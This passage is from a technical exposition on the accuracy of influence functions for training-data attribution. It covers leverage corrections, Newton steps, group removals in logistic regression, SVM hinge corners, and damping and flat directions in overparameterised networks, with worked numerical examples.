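θ̂(−1/n) − θ̂ = −(1/n)rH⁻¹x / (1 − h).

The numerator is the influence estimate, since rH⁻¹x = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), so the true change is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. In the three-point data, h is x²/6, which is 1/6 for the two examples with x = 1 and 2/3 for the example with x = 2. Dividing the estimates by 1 − h turns 0.25 into 0.30 when h = 1/6, and −1/3 into −1 when h = 2/3.

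The result dates from the 1970s. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves it for deletion with the Sherman–Morrison formula, and *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives the version for any weight. For the point (2, 6), the slope of the response function rises from 1 at full weight to 9 at removal, and the average slope over that range, 3, gives the exact change.

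An example's leverage h is also the amount its own prediction rises when we raise its label by one unit and refit the model, so an example with high leverage largely determines its own prediction. For instance, changing (2, 6) to (2, 7) raises the prediction at x = 2 from 5 to 5.67.

If the model is refitted without an example, that example's residual becomes r/(1 − h). For the three examples, the residuals grow from −1.5, −0.5 and 1 to −1.8, −0.6 and 3. A single fit therefore gives the prediction error for every example as if the model had been fitted without it. Cook's distance follows from the same formula and equals the squared studentised residual times h/(p(1 − h)). In Cook's employment data, 1951 outranked 1956 because it had higher leverage.

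### The influence estimate and the Newton step

The factor 1 − h comes from the Hessian. Without (2, 6), the training objective (still divided by three) has a gradient of 2/3 at θ̂ = 2.5. Its curvature is (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, whereas the original curvature was 2. Two estimates of the change are then

influence estimate: −(2/3)/2 = −1/3

Newton step: −(2/3)/(2/3) = −1.

The influence estimate and the Newton step both multiply the same gradient by an inverse Hessian. The influence estimate uses the old Hessian, which still includes the deleted example, while the Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data. Because the objective is quadratic, the Newton step gives the retrained parameters exactly, so the influence estimate's error comes entirely from using the old Hessian.

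With several parameters, removing an example moves the parameters along the direction H⁻¹x and leaves a fraction 1 − h of the original curvature in that direction. The leverage h is therefore the share of that curvature that the example supplied. The influence estimate has the right direction but is too small, because it uses the curvature from before the removal. When we add weight instead, the estimate is too large. For example, a second copy of (2, 6) raises θ by 0.2, but the estimate is 0.33.

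*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) splits the error of the influence estimate into two parts for losses more general than least squares. The first is the gap between the true effect and the Newton step, which involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss and so vanishes for quadratic losses. The second is the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate. For least squares, only the second part remains, and it grows when removing a group changes the Hessian more.

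Higher-order Taylor approximations of the response function close the gap gradually. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that the successive orders correspond to the terms of the series

1/(1 − h) = 1 + h + h² + h³ + …

The influence estimate keeps only the leading 1 of the series, so it does not account for leverage. For the point (1, 1), the first three orders of approximation give 0.25, 0.292 and 0.299, and the third is close to the true value of 0.30. For (2, 6), they give −0.33, −0.56 and −0.70, and the third is still far from the true value of −1.

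Even when the change in the parameters is exact, the estimated change in the loss may not be. Removing (2, 6) raises the loss on it from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate this kind of increase by multiplying the change in the parameters by the slope of the loss. Here, that gives 0.67 with the influence estimate and 2 with the Newton step. The Newton figure is half the actual increase because the method replaces the loss with its tangent. Evaluating the loss at the new parameters, θ = 1.5, gives the full increase of 4.

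### When leverage is small

The leverages of the n examples each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, the number of parameters, so their average is p/n. In a regression with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.001, and the influence estimate for a typical example is about 0.1% too small. The estimate is therefore accurate for most examples when n is much larger than p.

It does not make the estimate accurate for all of them. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that, in a model with an intercept, leverage increases with the distance of an example's inputs from the centre of the data, measured relative to the data's spread. Rare features also raise leverage. A least-squares model of the hospital data described earlier, with 127 features and about 20,000 patients, would have an average leverage of about 0.006. But only four patients have the feature that marks a young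 child, so each of them would have a leverage of at least 1/4, and deleting one would move the parameters at least a third further than the influence estimate predicts. If only one patient had the feature, that patient's leverage would be exactly 1.

When an example has h = 1, the formula no longer applies, because the remaining data do not determine all the parameters. The full model fits the example perfectly, so its residual and influence estimate are both zero, even though deleting it would leave a parameter undetermined.

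We can see the approach to this limit by moving the third example outwards along the line y = 3x and keeping (1, 1) and (1, 2) fixed:

| Third example | Leverage | Estimated change in θ if removed | True change in θ if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| (2, 6) | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| (4, 12) | 0.89 | −0.15 | −1.33 |
| (10, 30) | 0.98 | −0.03 | −1.47 |

The further out an example lies, the more it determines the fitted line, but the smaller its estimated influence becomes. This is because the line passes so close to the example that its residual is small, and because the example also increases the curvature, which the formula divides by. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) proves for least squares in general that an example's influence score shrinks like 1/λ² as its inputs are multiplied by a growing factor λ.

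Unequal leverage can also reverse the ranking of examples. Changing the third example to (2, 4) gives θ̂ = 1.83. The influence estimates are +0.14 for removing (1, 1) and −0.11 for removing (2, 4), so (1, 1) appears more influential. The true changes are +0.17 and −0.33, so removing (2, 4) has twice the effect.

Hu and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur whenever every label lies exactly on a linear model except for two, whose examples have different leverages. For some ratio of the two label errors, the influence function identifies the wrong example as the one whose removal would most raise a particular test prediction. They present this as a challenge to the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. That view is reasonable for a typical example in a large data set, but a search for the most influential example is likely to turn up extreme examples,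 for which the estimate is worst.

In least squares, computing h and dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the exact answer with little extra computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose replacing the influence estimate for each single example with its Newton step. In linear models this means multiplying the estimate by 1/(1 − h), with no further matrix inversion. They tested the method on logistic regression, where the corrected estimate is no longer exact. On a data set of film reviews with 512 features, the corrected and uncorrected estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than features. As they reduced the number of reviews, the uncorrected estimate became less accurate while the corrected one stayed accurate.

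For problems with many parameters per example, theorists leave the example out of the Hessian from the start. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a relation of this form for losses that need not be quadratic, with a remaining error of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors.

A penalty on large parameters reduces leverage because it adds curvature that doesn't come from the examples. Nickl and colleagues include a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖², which turns least squares into ridge regression. If the penalty stays fixed when an example is removed, the deletion formula remains exact, provided H includes the penalty's curvature. Adding θ² to the three-point objective raises H from 2 to 4 and halves the leverage of (2, 6) to 1/3. The estimated change on removal is then −0.58 and the true change is −0.88, or 1.5 times the estimate, compared with 3 times without the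 penalty.

With a ridge penalty, the average leverage is below p/n. *TICDA* (2026), which traces a model's predictions about tabular data to the labelled rows supplied with the query, uses this bound to argue that the first-order score is close to exact deletion for most rows. The argument holds for ridge regression on fixed features. If deleting a row also changed the features, the deletion formula would miss that part of the effect.

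## Linear classifiers: logistic regression and the support vector machine

Logistic regression predicts which of two labels an example has. Its loss is smooth and convex but not quadratic, so the Hessian changes with the parameters and, unlike in least squares, no closed formula gives the exact effect of deleting a training example. The support vector machine (SVM) is also linear and convex, but its loss has a corner where the second derivative does not exist.

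### The logistic formula and its factors

Write the label y as 1 or −1. The model gives label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L(z, θ) = log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)).

Let q = σ(−yθᵀx) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Differentiating the loss once and then again gives

∇L(z, θ) = −qyx

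∇²L(z, θ) = q(1 − q)xxᵀ.

The Hessian H is the average of the second expression over the training examples, plus the second derivatives of any penalty. With the penalty kept apart from the examples' losses, the influence on test loss is

−(y_test y) × q_test × q × x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

The factor q is the example's error. If the model assigns 99% probability to an email's correct label, q is 0.01, and if it assigns 40%, q is 0.6. With the same inputs, the second email has sixty times the influence of the first. Unlike a residual in least squares, q cannot exceed 1, so a wrong label has a limited effect unless the inputs are also large. The test example's error q_test scales all the influences on that example equally, so it does not affect their ranking.

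The last factor, x_testᵀH⁻¹x, compares the two inputs after allowing for the curvature of the objective. It can be negative even if the plain product x_testᵀx is positive. Suppose two pixels tend to be bright together, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. For x = (1, 0) and x_test = (1, 2), the plain product is 1, but x_testᵀH⁻¹x is about −1.7. If both images have the same label, upweighting the training image increases the loss on the test image.

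Koh and Liang found many such cases in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹ in the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it. This had to happen because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the harmful images were 7s. Leaving out q instead made the formula overestimate the influence of many images that the model already classified well.

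The same factors can help find wrong labels. An example's influence on its own loss has size q²xᵀH⁻¹x, which combines its error with how unusual its inputs are. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 training emails and simulated a reviewer who checked emails and corrected any wrong labels. Checking emails by self-influence, largest first, repaired the data faster than checking them by training loss, largest first, so the curvature factor seems to have added useful information.

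### The retraining test on ten digits

With ten classes, the model has one parameter vector per class. For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, this gives 7,840 parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's vector is the predicted probability of that class times x, minus x if the class is the correct one. The influence formula is otherwise the same.

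Koh and Liang retrained this model without each of the 500 most influential of its 55,000 training images in turn, using an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared length of θ) of strength 0.01. For a test image that the model had classified wrongly, they compared each change in the test loss with the estimate. The two matched closely, and Koh and Liang report the same pattern for other test images.

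The product with H⁻¹ can also be approximated with less computation by using the curvature of one randomly drawn image at each step. Ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates. Estimates from a single run were noisier but still identified the most influential images.

The penalty matters to this result because, without it, the ten-class model has no unique minimiser. Adding the same vector to all ten parameter vectors leaves every probability unchanged. An unpenalised two-class model has no minimiser at all if a plane separates the classes perfectly, since scaling up a separating θ keeps lowering the loss. The penalty also limits each example's leverage, meaning its share of the curvature, which could otherwise be large with one parameter for every seven images.

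The test covers only 500 images, all with a large predicted influence, so it would have left out any image with a large true effect but a small predicted one, like the distant points in least squares.

### Removing many examples at once

Because gradients add up, the estimated change from removing a group of k examples is the sum of the individual estimates:

(1/n)H⁻¹ × (the sum of the k gradients).

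Assessing groups therefore takes little compute, since one pass over the training data gives the estimates needed for every possible group. But removing some examples reduces the objective's curvature, so removing the next one moves the minimiser further than its individual estimate predicts.

The retrained parameter can be computed exactly in a small example with 100 emails, 50 of them spam, and a model whose only input is the constant 1, so that θ sets one spam probability for all emails. Training gives θ̂ = 0, a probability of one half. If we remove k spam emails and retrain, the parameter becomes log((50 − k)/50). The influence estimate is −k/50, and the Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining emails, gives −2k/(100 − k).

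| Spam emails removed | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0200 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 |
| 10 | −0.200 | −0.222 | −0.223 |
| 25 | −0.500 | −0.667 | −0.693 |
| 40 | −0.800 | −1.333 | −1.609 |

For a small group of k removed emails, the error of the influence estimate is approximately ½(k/50)², so it grows with the square of k, while the estimate grows in proportion to k. With 25 emails removed, the error is 0.193, of which 0.167 is the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step, and 0.026 is the gap between the Newton step and retraining.

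Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained logistic regression with an L2 penalty on five data sets: hospital readmissions, spam, images of dogs and fish, MNIST, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. For each data set, they chose up to 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model once without each group. They wanted to make the approximation fail, so most groups consisted of similar examples, such as clusters, examples with close values of one feature, or examples with a large influence of the same sign on one test case. They also included random groups for comparison.

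The absolute errors were often large, but the estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, was between 0.89 and 0.99 for the effects on a test prediction, on a test loss and on the removed group's loss. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so the tangent overstates a fall in the loss, which counteracts the usual underestimate.

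The estimated and actual rankings were also similar for groups that the researchers had not constructed. In the chemical and disease data, automatic rules had labelled the sentences, and the estimated and actual effects of removing each rule's sentences had a rank correlation of 1. For a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation across workers was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of sentence pairs a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

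### What the error bounds require

Koh and colleagues bound the two parts of the error separately. For the part between retraining and the Newton step, suppose that the output of interest changes by at most C_f per unit of distance in θ, that each example's Hessian changes by at most C_H per unit, and that no example's gradient at θ̂ is longer than C_ℓ. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of H, including the penalty. Written for an average loss instead of their summed loss, the bound is

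k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (n²μ³).

This part of the error was mostly very small on the data sets where they computed the Newton step, although it was larger for the hospital data.

Most of the error therefore lay between the Newton step and the influence estimate. For a test prediction θᵀx_test, this part equals

x_testᵀH^(−1/2) D H^(−1/2)g, with D = (I − H^(−1/2)KH^(−1/2))⁻¹ − I.

Here g is 1/n times the sum of the group's gradients, and K is the curvature that the group contributes to H. For a single example, D reduces to h/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. For a group, D is a matrix, so it can change the direction of the estimated parameter change as well as increase its length.

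The paper uses this to construct cases where the influence estimate fails. The first data set has 120 artificial examples in 60 dimensions. The paper selects the pairs of examples for which D rotates the change most, then solves for a test input on which the influence estimates and Newton steps are almost uncorrelated. For some pairs, the two have opposite signs. In a second data set, each removed group consists of copies of a single point. The influence estimate always has the right sign but is too small, by factors that vary so much between groups that it ranks them badly. The high rank correlation in the paper's other experiments therefore depends on the data sets, and convexity does not guarantee it.

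The bounds are also far too loose to explain the results. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) mainly criticises earlier proofs for assuming a minimum curvature μ at every θ. Logistic loss has no positive minimum, because q(1 − q) falls exponentially towards zero as the parameters grow. Only the penalty provides one, and it is usually small. In the spam data of Koh and colleagues, the penalty contributes a curvature of 0.001, and if there is no other curvature, 1/μ³ is a billion. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to d/n, as it should for the best test loss with d features, the earlier bound scales as k²n/d², which grows with more data.

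Rubinstein and Hopkins need curvature only near the point that the Newton step reaches. If the Hessian were constant along the step, the gradient of the loss on the remaining data would be zero at that point. If the Hessian changes slowly, the gradient there is small, with size at most C. If the curvature is also at least c within a distance r of the point, moving a distance s away from it adds at least cs to the outward slope, so the loss rises once s exceeds C/c. When C/c is less than r, a local minimum therefore lies within C/c of the point, and for a convex loss this minimum is the retrained model.

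To obtain explicit rates, they apply the result to logistic regression without a penalty, with n examples whose d features follow independent standard normal distributions. They assume that k and d are both much smaller than √n, and that the best parameters for the whole population have a length that does not grow with n. With high probability over the training data, the distances between the parameter estimates have these orders, apart from logarithmic factors:

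| Distance | Average over random groups of k | Worst group of k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained parameters | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | √(kd) × (k + d)/n² | (k² + √k × d^(3/2))/n² |

These are lower as well as upper bounds, so better proofs cannot improve them. Removing k random examples moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, because k random gradients of length about √d add up to a vector of length about √(kd). Dividing the bounds by the size of this move gives a relative error of order √(kd)/n for the Newton step and (k + d)/n for the influence estimate. With a million examples, 100 features and a single removal, the relative error is about one in 100,000 for the Newton step and one in 10,000 for the influence estimate.

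For random groups, the advantage of the Newton step is greatest when k and d differ widely. For the worst group, the advantage disappears once k is much larger than d, because both distances are then of order k²/n². These rates are for the distance between parameter vectors in an idealised problem, not for the error in a particular prediction.

Fisher and colleagues (2022) also prove bounds that hold at a finite n, but these bound the difference between the influence computed from a sample and the influence computed from the whole population. They help judge whether an influence score would persist in new data, but they do not measure how well the score predicts the result of retraining on the same data.

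### Corrections that remain cheap

The Newton step takes a lot of computation for groups because each group needs its own inverse Hessian. The relative error of (k + d)/n suggests a correction that takes less computation. Here d/n is the average leverage of an example, and k/n is the share of the data removed.

Rescaled influence corrects each example's estimate for leverage by dividing it by 1 − h. For a group, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the corrected estimates. In logistic regression, the leverage is

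h = q(1 − q)xᵀH⁻¹x/n.

The sum still treats a group's members independently, so individual scores can simply be added. It is close to the Newton step for the whole group if no single example supplies nearly all the curvature in any direction and different examples supply curvature in nearly unrelated directions.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compared the methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates mostly matched the results of retraining, as the Newton steps did, while the uncorrected estimates were too small. For sounds, the rescaled estimates also had noticeable errors. For images of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples, the uncorrected estimates became accurate only under a strong penalty.

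Their results for cats and dogs weaken the earlier finding that influence functions rank groups well. The amount of underestimation depended on how the groups were chosen, so the uncorrected estimates put the groups in the wrong order, and rescaling corrected it. They suggest that rank correlation is high when most examples have a similar factor 1/(1 − h). Since that factor is never below 1, it would also explain why the estimates are usually too small.

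Rescaling does not correct for the share of the data removed. In the example with 100 emails, every email has a leverage of 0.01, so rescaling changes the estimate for 25 removals only from −0.500 to −0.505, while the true change is −0.693. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore propose a second factor, n/(n − k), which brings the estimate to −0.673. They prove that this doubly rescaled estimate has errors of the same order as the Newton step for random groups. For the worst groups, the first rescaling is enough. In tests that removed random groups from artificial data and film reviews, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large groups.

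In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) instead keep the ε² term of the response function. They hold the total weight constant, so the first-order estimate already contains the factor n/(n − k). The second-order term is the same curvature correction that Sun and colleagues use. It enlarges the estimated change in directions where the group is more curved than average and reduces it where the group is less curved. The method assumes that third derivatives are small, which Basu and colleagues found approximately true for their classifiers.

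When half the training data was removed from a logistic regression on MNIST, the second-order estimates had a correlation with retraining more than 55% higher than the first-order estimates did. But unlike rescaled influence, the second-order estimate is not a sum of individual scores, so finding the most influential group requires searching over combinations of training points.

### The corner in the hinge loss

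All these corrections rely on second derivatives. An SVM is a linear classifier with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s = ywᵀx is the margin and w is the parameter vector. The loss decreases linearly until the margin reaches 1 and is zero after that. Its second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at s = 1, where it does not exist.

Koh and Liang trained an SVM to distinguish 1s from 7s by minimising

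0.005‖w‖² + the average hinge loss.

They set the derivatives at the corner to zero, computed the influence on a wrongly classified test image, and retrained without each of the 100 most influential training images. The formula overestimated the changes considerably because the examples contribute nothing to the Hessian H, which is just the penalty's curvature, 0.01 in every direction. Its inverse multiplies every gradient by 100, as if the other examples did nothing to hold the parameters in place.

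Examples at the corner can keep the parameters from moving when another example is removed. Take ten examples that all have the input 1, six with label 1 and four with label −1, and the same penalty. Just below w = 1, the slope of the objective is 0.01 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.19. Just above, the six positive examples have zero loss and the slope is 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.41, so the minimum is at w = 1. If we remove one negative example, the slopes become −0.29 and 0.31, and the minimum stays at w = 1, but the influence formula predicts that w increases by (1/10) × 1/0.01 = 10.

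The zero-gradient condition fails here too, since the slope jumps from negative to positive without passing through zero. At a corner of a convex function, the condition for a minimum is instead that zero lies between the slopes on the two sides. This condition identifies the minimum, but we can't differentiate it to find how the minimum moves.

Koh and Liang solved the problem by computing the influence with a smoothed hinge,

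t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the original as t goes to zero. They did not retrain the SVM with this loss, but used its derivatives at the original parameters. With t = 0.001, the estimates closely matched the changes from retraining with the original hinge, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95. With t = 0.1, the correlation was 0.91.

The smoothed loss has a second derivative of 1/(4t) at the old corner. In the ten-example problem, t = 0.001 raises the curvature from 0.01 to about 150, and the estimated increase falls from 10 to 0.0007. With t = 0.1 the estimate is 0.07, because a wider corner is less curved. At t = 0.001 the smoothed and original losses are indistinguishable on a graph, so a close match between loss values is weak evidence that influence estimates will agree.

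Setting t too small can bring back the overestimate, because the smoothed curvature is concentrated within a few multiples of t around the corner. If training has placed the examples slightly off the corner, and t is much smaller than that error, the curvature at those examples disappears.

### Penalties with a corner, and ReLU networks

A penalty can have a corner even if the loss is smooth. The L1 penalty, c times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, has a corner wherever a parameter is zero, and it often sets parameters to exactly zero. The theorems of Rubinstein and Hopkins do not cover such penalties.

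The influence formula can fail when the penalty has a corner, as the parcels that took 1, 2 and 6 days show. With the penalty c|θ|, the prediction is the mean less c, or zero if the mean is below c. For c = 2.5 the prediction is 0.5 days. If we treat the penalty as part of each example's loss, the formula gives a drop of 1 day, to −0.5, for removing the 6-day parcel. Retraining gives 0, because the parameter stops at the corner. For c = 3.5 the prediction starts at 0 and stays there under any small change in the parcels' weights, so every influence is zero, but removing the 1-day parcel raises the prediction to 0.5.

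With several parameters, the derivative exists if the parameters at zero stay at zero under small changes in a training example's weight. We can then apply the usual formula to the non-zero parameters alone. The estimate for removing the example entirely is reliable only if the same parameters stay at zero as its weight falls to zero.

Many neural networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), to the output of each hidden unit, and this function has a similar corner. Koh and Liang point out the resemblance and suggest that one could train a non-smooth model and use smoothed components only to calculate influence. The SVM result supports that idea for a convex model with one corner per example, but it doesn't test the idea on ReLU networks. The neural network in their retraining experiment used tanh, which is smooth.

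A neural network should also differ from the SVM in some ways. The usual classification loss is curved in the network's outputs, so the Hessian does not reduce to the penalty term the way the SVM's does. If no training example lies exactly at a corner of any hidden unit, the objective is smooth around the trained parameters and the derivative can exist without smoothing. Removing an example may still push others across a corner, an effect that the second derivatives at the trained parameters cannot capture. Smoothing every unit would also change the inputs to later layers, so the trained parameters might no longer be close to a minimum of the smoothed objective.

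Basu and colleagues tried first- and second-order group influence on deep networks and found that neither gave good estimates. Corners alone cannot explain this, because a deep network's objective is also not convex and retraining may lead to a different minimum.

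## A network with many minimisers

The influence formula requires the Hessian of the training objective R to be invertible at the trained parameters θ̂. If a network has more parameters than its training data can determine, this Hessian is usually not invertible, even when training has brought the gradient to zero, because some changes to the parameters leave R unchanged.

Two parameters are enough to show how the formula then fails. Take a linear model with the prediction θᵀx and a single training example, which has the input (1, 1) and the label 2. The objective is

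R(θ) = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²,

which is zero everywhere on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Suppose training ended at θ̂ = (1, 1). Now add ε times the loss of a new example with the input (1, 0) and the label 0, which is L = ½θ₁².

For every ε above zero, the only minimiser is (0, 2), where both losses are zero. For ε below zero, there is no minimiser, because moving along the line keeps R at zero while εL falls without limit. The response function therefore jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 2) as soon as ε is positive, and has no derivative at zero.

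The linear equations for the influence have no solution either. All four entries of H are 1 and ∇L(θ̂) is (1, 0), so an influence (d₁, d₂) would have to satisfy both d₁ + d₂ = −1 and d₁ + d₂ = 0.

The step that breaks is the assumption that θ̂(ε) approaches θ̂ as ε shrinks. Here the change Δ is (−1, 1) for every positive ε. The zero-gradient condition at the new minimiser is

HΔ + ε∇L(θ̂) + ε∇²L(θ̂)Δ = 0.

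HΔ is zero because Δ points along the line of minimisers, and the other two terms, ε(1, 0) and ε(−1, 0), cancel. The derivation drops the last term as negligible, but here it is as large as the one it keeps. A Newton step keeps both and lands exactly on (0, 2).

### Where flat directions come from

A flat direction is one in which the parameters can move without changing R. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that at a local minimum every flat direction v satisfies Hv = 0, so even one flat direction makes H singular.

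Symmetry produces some of them. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and the bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weights that leave it changes no output. A shortage of data produces many more. If f is the network's output for an example, the Hessian of its squared-error loss ½(f − y)² is

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

When the network fits every example exactly, the second part is zero and H is an average of n matrices of rank one. The rank of H is therefore at most n, so R has no curvature in at least p − n independent directions. A network with one output and a million parameters that fits 10,000 examples exactly has at least 990,000 such directions. According to *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026), if the n gradients ∇f are linearly independent, the minimisers near θ̂ form a smooth surface, and R curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it.

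The formula can still work when there are flat directions, provided the added loss also has zero slope along them. The equations for the influence then have infinitely many solutions, which differ only along the flat directions, and the pseudoinverse of H gives the shortest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explicitly assume this zero slope and note that it holds automatically for any symmetry that the example's loss shares with R, as with the ReLU rescaling. It also holds for every training example in least squares, since the example's input x contributes to H. The new example above violates the assumption because its gradient (1, 0) has a component along the line of minimisers.

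### Damping as a penalty on movement

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H before inverting it. Bae and colleagues derive the damped formula from an objective of its own:

R(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

This is a proximal objective, meaning that it penalises distance from the current parameters. Its zero-gradient condition is

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θ̂) = 0.

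At ε = 0 the solution is θ̂, because ∇R(θ̂) is zero and the penalty has no slope there. Differentiating with respect to ε, as in the original derivation, gives

(H + λI) × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

so the influence is −(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). At a local minimum H has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of H + λI is at least λ and the inverse exists. The damped formula is thus the exact derivative for a problem in which moving away from θ̂ has a cost. Leave-one-out retraining has no such cost, and the two answers can differ widely.

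In the two-parameter example, λ = 0.01 gives an influence of about (−50.2, 49.8), and other values of λ give very different answers.

| Damping λ | Influence on θ₁ | Influence on θ₂ | Influence on θ₁ + θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −500.2 | 499.8 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −50.2 | 49.8 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −5.24 | 4.76 | −0.48 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In a direction with curvature h, the damped formula divides the gradient by h + λ. Along (1, 1) the curvature is 2, so a small λ has little effect. Along (1, −1) the curvature is zero, so the formula divides by λ alone, and making λ ten times smaller makes the influence ten times larger. The influence on a prediction that depends only on θ₁ + θ₂ is therefore insensitive to a small λ, while the influence on θ₁ depends almost entirely on λ.

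A small λ also limits how large ε can be, because the estimate is good only while ε is small compared with λ. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the minimiser of the proximal objective and the estimate both round to (0.95, 1.05). With ε = 0.1, the minimiser is (0.17, 1.83) but the estimate is (−4.02, 5.98).

How much this matters in a real network depends on how much the output of interest changes along the flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured this for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, and found that the output's gradient had only a tiny component along those directions. Directions with low but non-zero curvature can matter more. When *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) restricted the calculation to directions of high curvature on two image data sets, the estimates predicted the effects of retraining much less well.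 A large λ could also make the estimates less accurate, because it suppresses the directions of low curvature most.

The same paper shows that damping can enter unannounced. Many programs approximate H⁻¹ by adding up J terms of a series with step size α. In a direction of curvature h, the sum is

[1 − (1 − αh)ᴶ]/h,

which tends to αJ as h goes to zero. That is the factor that a damping of 1/(αJ) would give in a flat direction. A user who sets λ to zero but stops after 1,000 terms with α = 0.1 has in effect applied a damping of 0.01 there.

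*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for two-layer networks and compared estimates for groups of images with the results of retraining. The rank correlation barely changed for the paper's own method and was somewhat less stable for simpler estimates, so the choice of λ need not matter much within such a range. Checking this for a new network is awkward, however, because it requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) identifies this as a problem specific to tuning attribution methods.

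### Weight decay is a different remedy

Weight decay, the usual name for an L2 penalty in network training, also adds to the diagonal of the Hessian. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) counts (m − 1)d flat directions in a two-layer linear network with m hidden units, d inputs and fixed output weights. A penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² raises the curvature along each of them from zero to α.

Unlike damping, weight decay is part of the training objective, so retraining includes it. Adding 0.005‖θ‖² to the two-parameter objective moves the minimiser to about (0.995, 0.995), and the influence of the new example becomes about (−50.0, 49.5). This is close to the damped result for λ = 0.01, but it is the true derivative of the retrained parameters with respect to the example's weight, wherever training starts.

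Weight decay doesn't guarantee a unique minimiser in a deep network. It leaves separate minima and even some flat directions. For example, rotating the units of a linear hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the outputs nor ‖θ‖.

### Warm starts and cold starts

When an objective has several minimisers, the result of retraining depends on where it starts. A warm start continues from the trained parameters θ̂, while a cold start restarts from the original initial parameters. The two give the same result for a strongly convex objective, as *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) observes.

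Suppose one training example demands θ₁ = 1 and another demands θ₂ = 1, so that

R(θ) = ¼(θ₁ − 1)² + ¼(θ₂ − 1)².

Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the only minimiser, and the Hessian there is invertible. Deleting the second example leaves ¼(θ₁ − 1)², which is zero at every point with θ₁ = 1. A warm start stays at (1, 1) because the gradient there is already zero. A cold start from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0) because the remaining objective does not depend on θ₂.

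The deleted example has a leverage of 1 and a gradient of zero at (1, 1), so the formula predicts no change. That matches the warm start. After the cold start, however, the loss on the deleted example rises from 0 to ½.

Under squared loss, the estimate is likewise zero for any example that the network fits perfectly, however much the network relied on it. If the network fits every training example perfectly, all the estimates are zero. Under the usual classification loss, the gradients of well-fitted examples are very small but not exactly zero, because no predicted probability quite reaches 1.

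A label can affect the fitted parameters even when the model fits it perfectly. In least squares, a small change in an example's label moves the parameters at the rate H⁻¹x/n, while upweighting the example moves them at the rate rH⁻¹x, where r is its residual. The influence is therefore the response to the label multiplied by nr. Changing the second example's label from 1 to 2 moves θ₂ from 1 to 2, even though the example has zero residual and therefore zero influence.

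*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) compared the two quantities by changing training labels and refitting networks from a warm start. On MNIST, the response to the labels predicted the resulting shifts with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Influence scores had an R² of −0.20, which is worse than always predicting the average shift. The influence formula estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, so these results don't show an error in the formula, but they do give a reason not to read a low score as a sign that the label had no effect.

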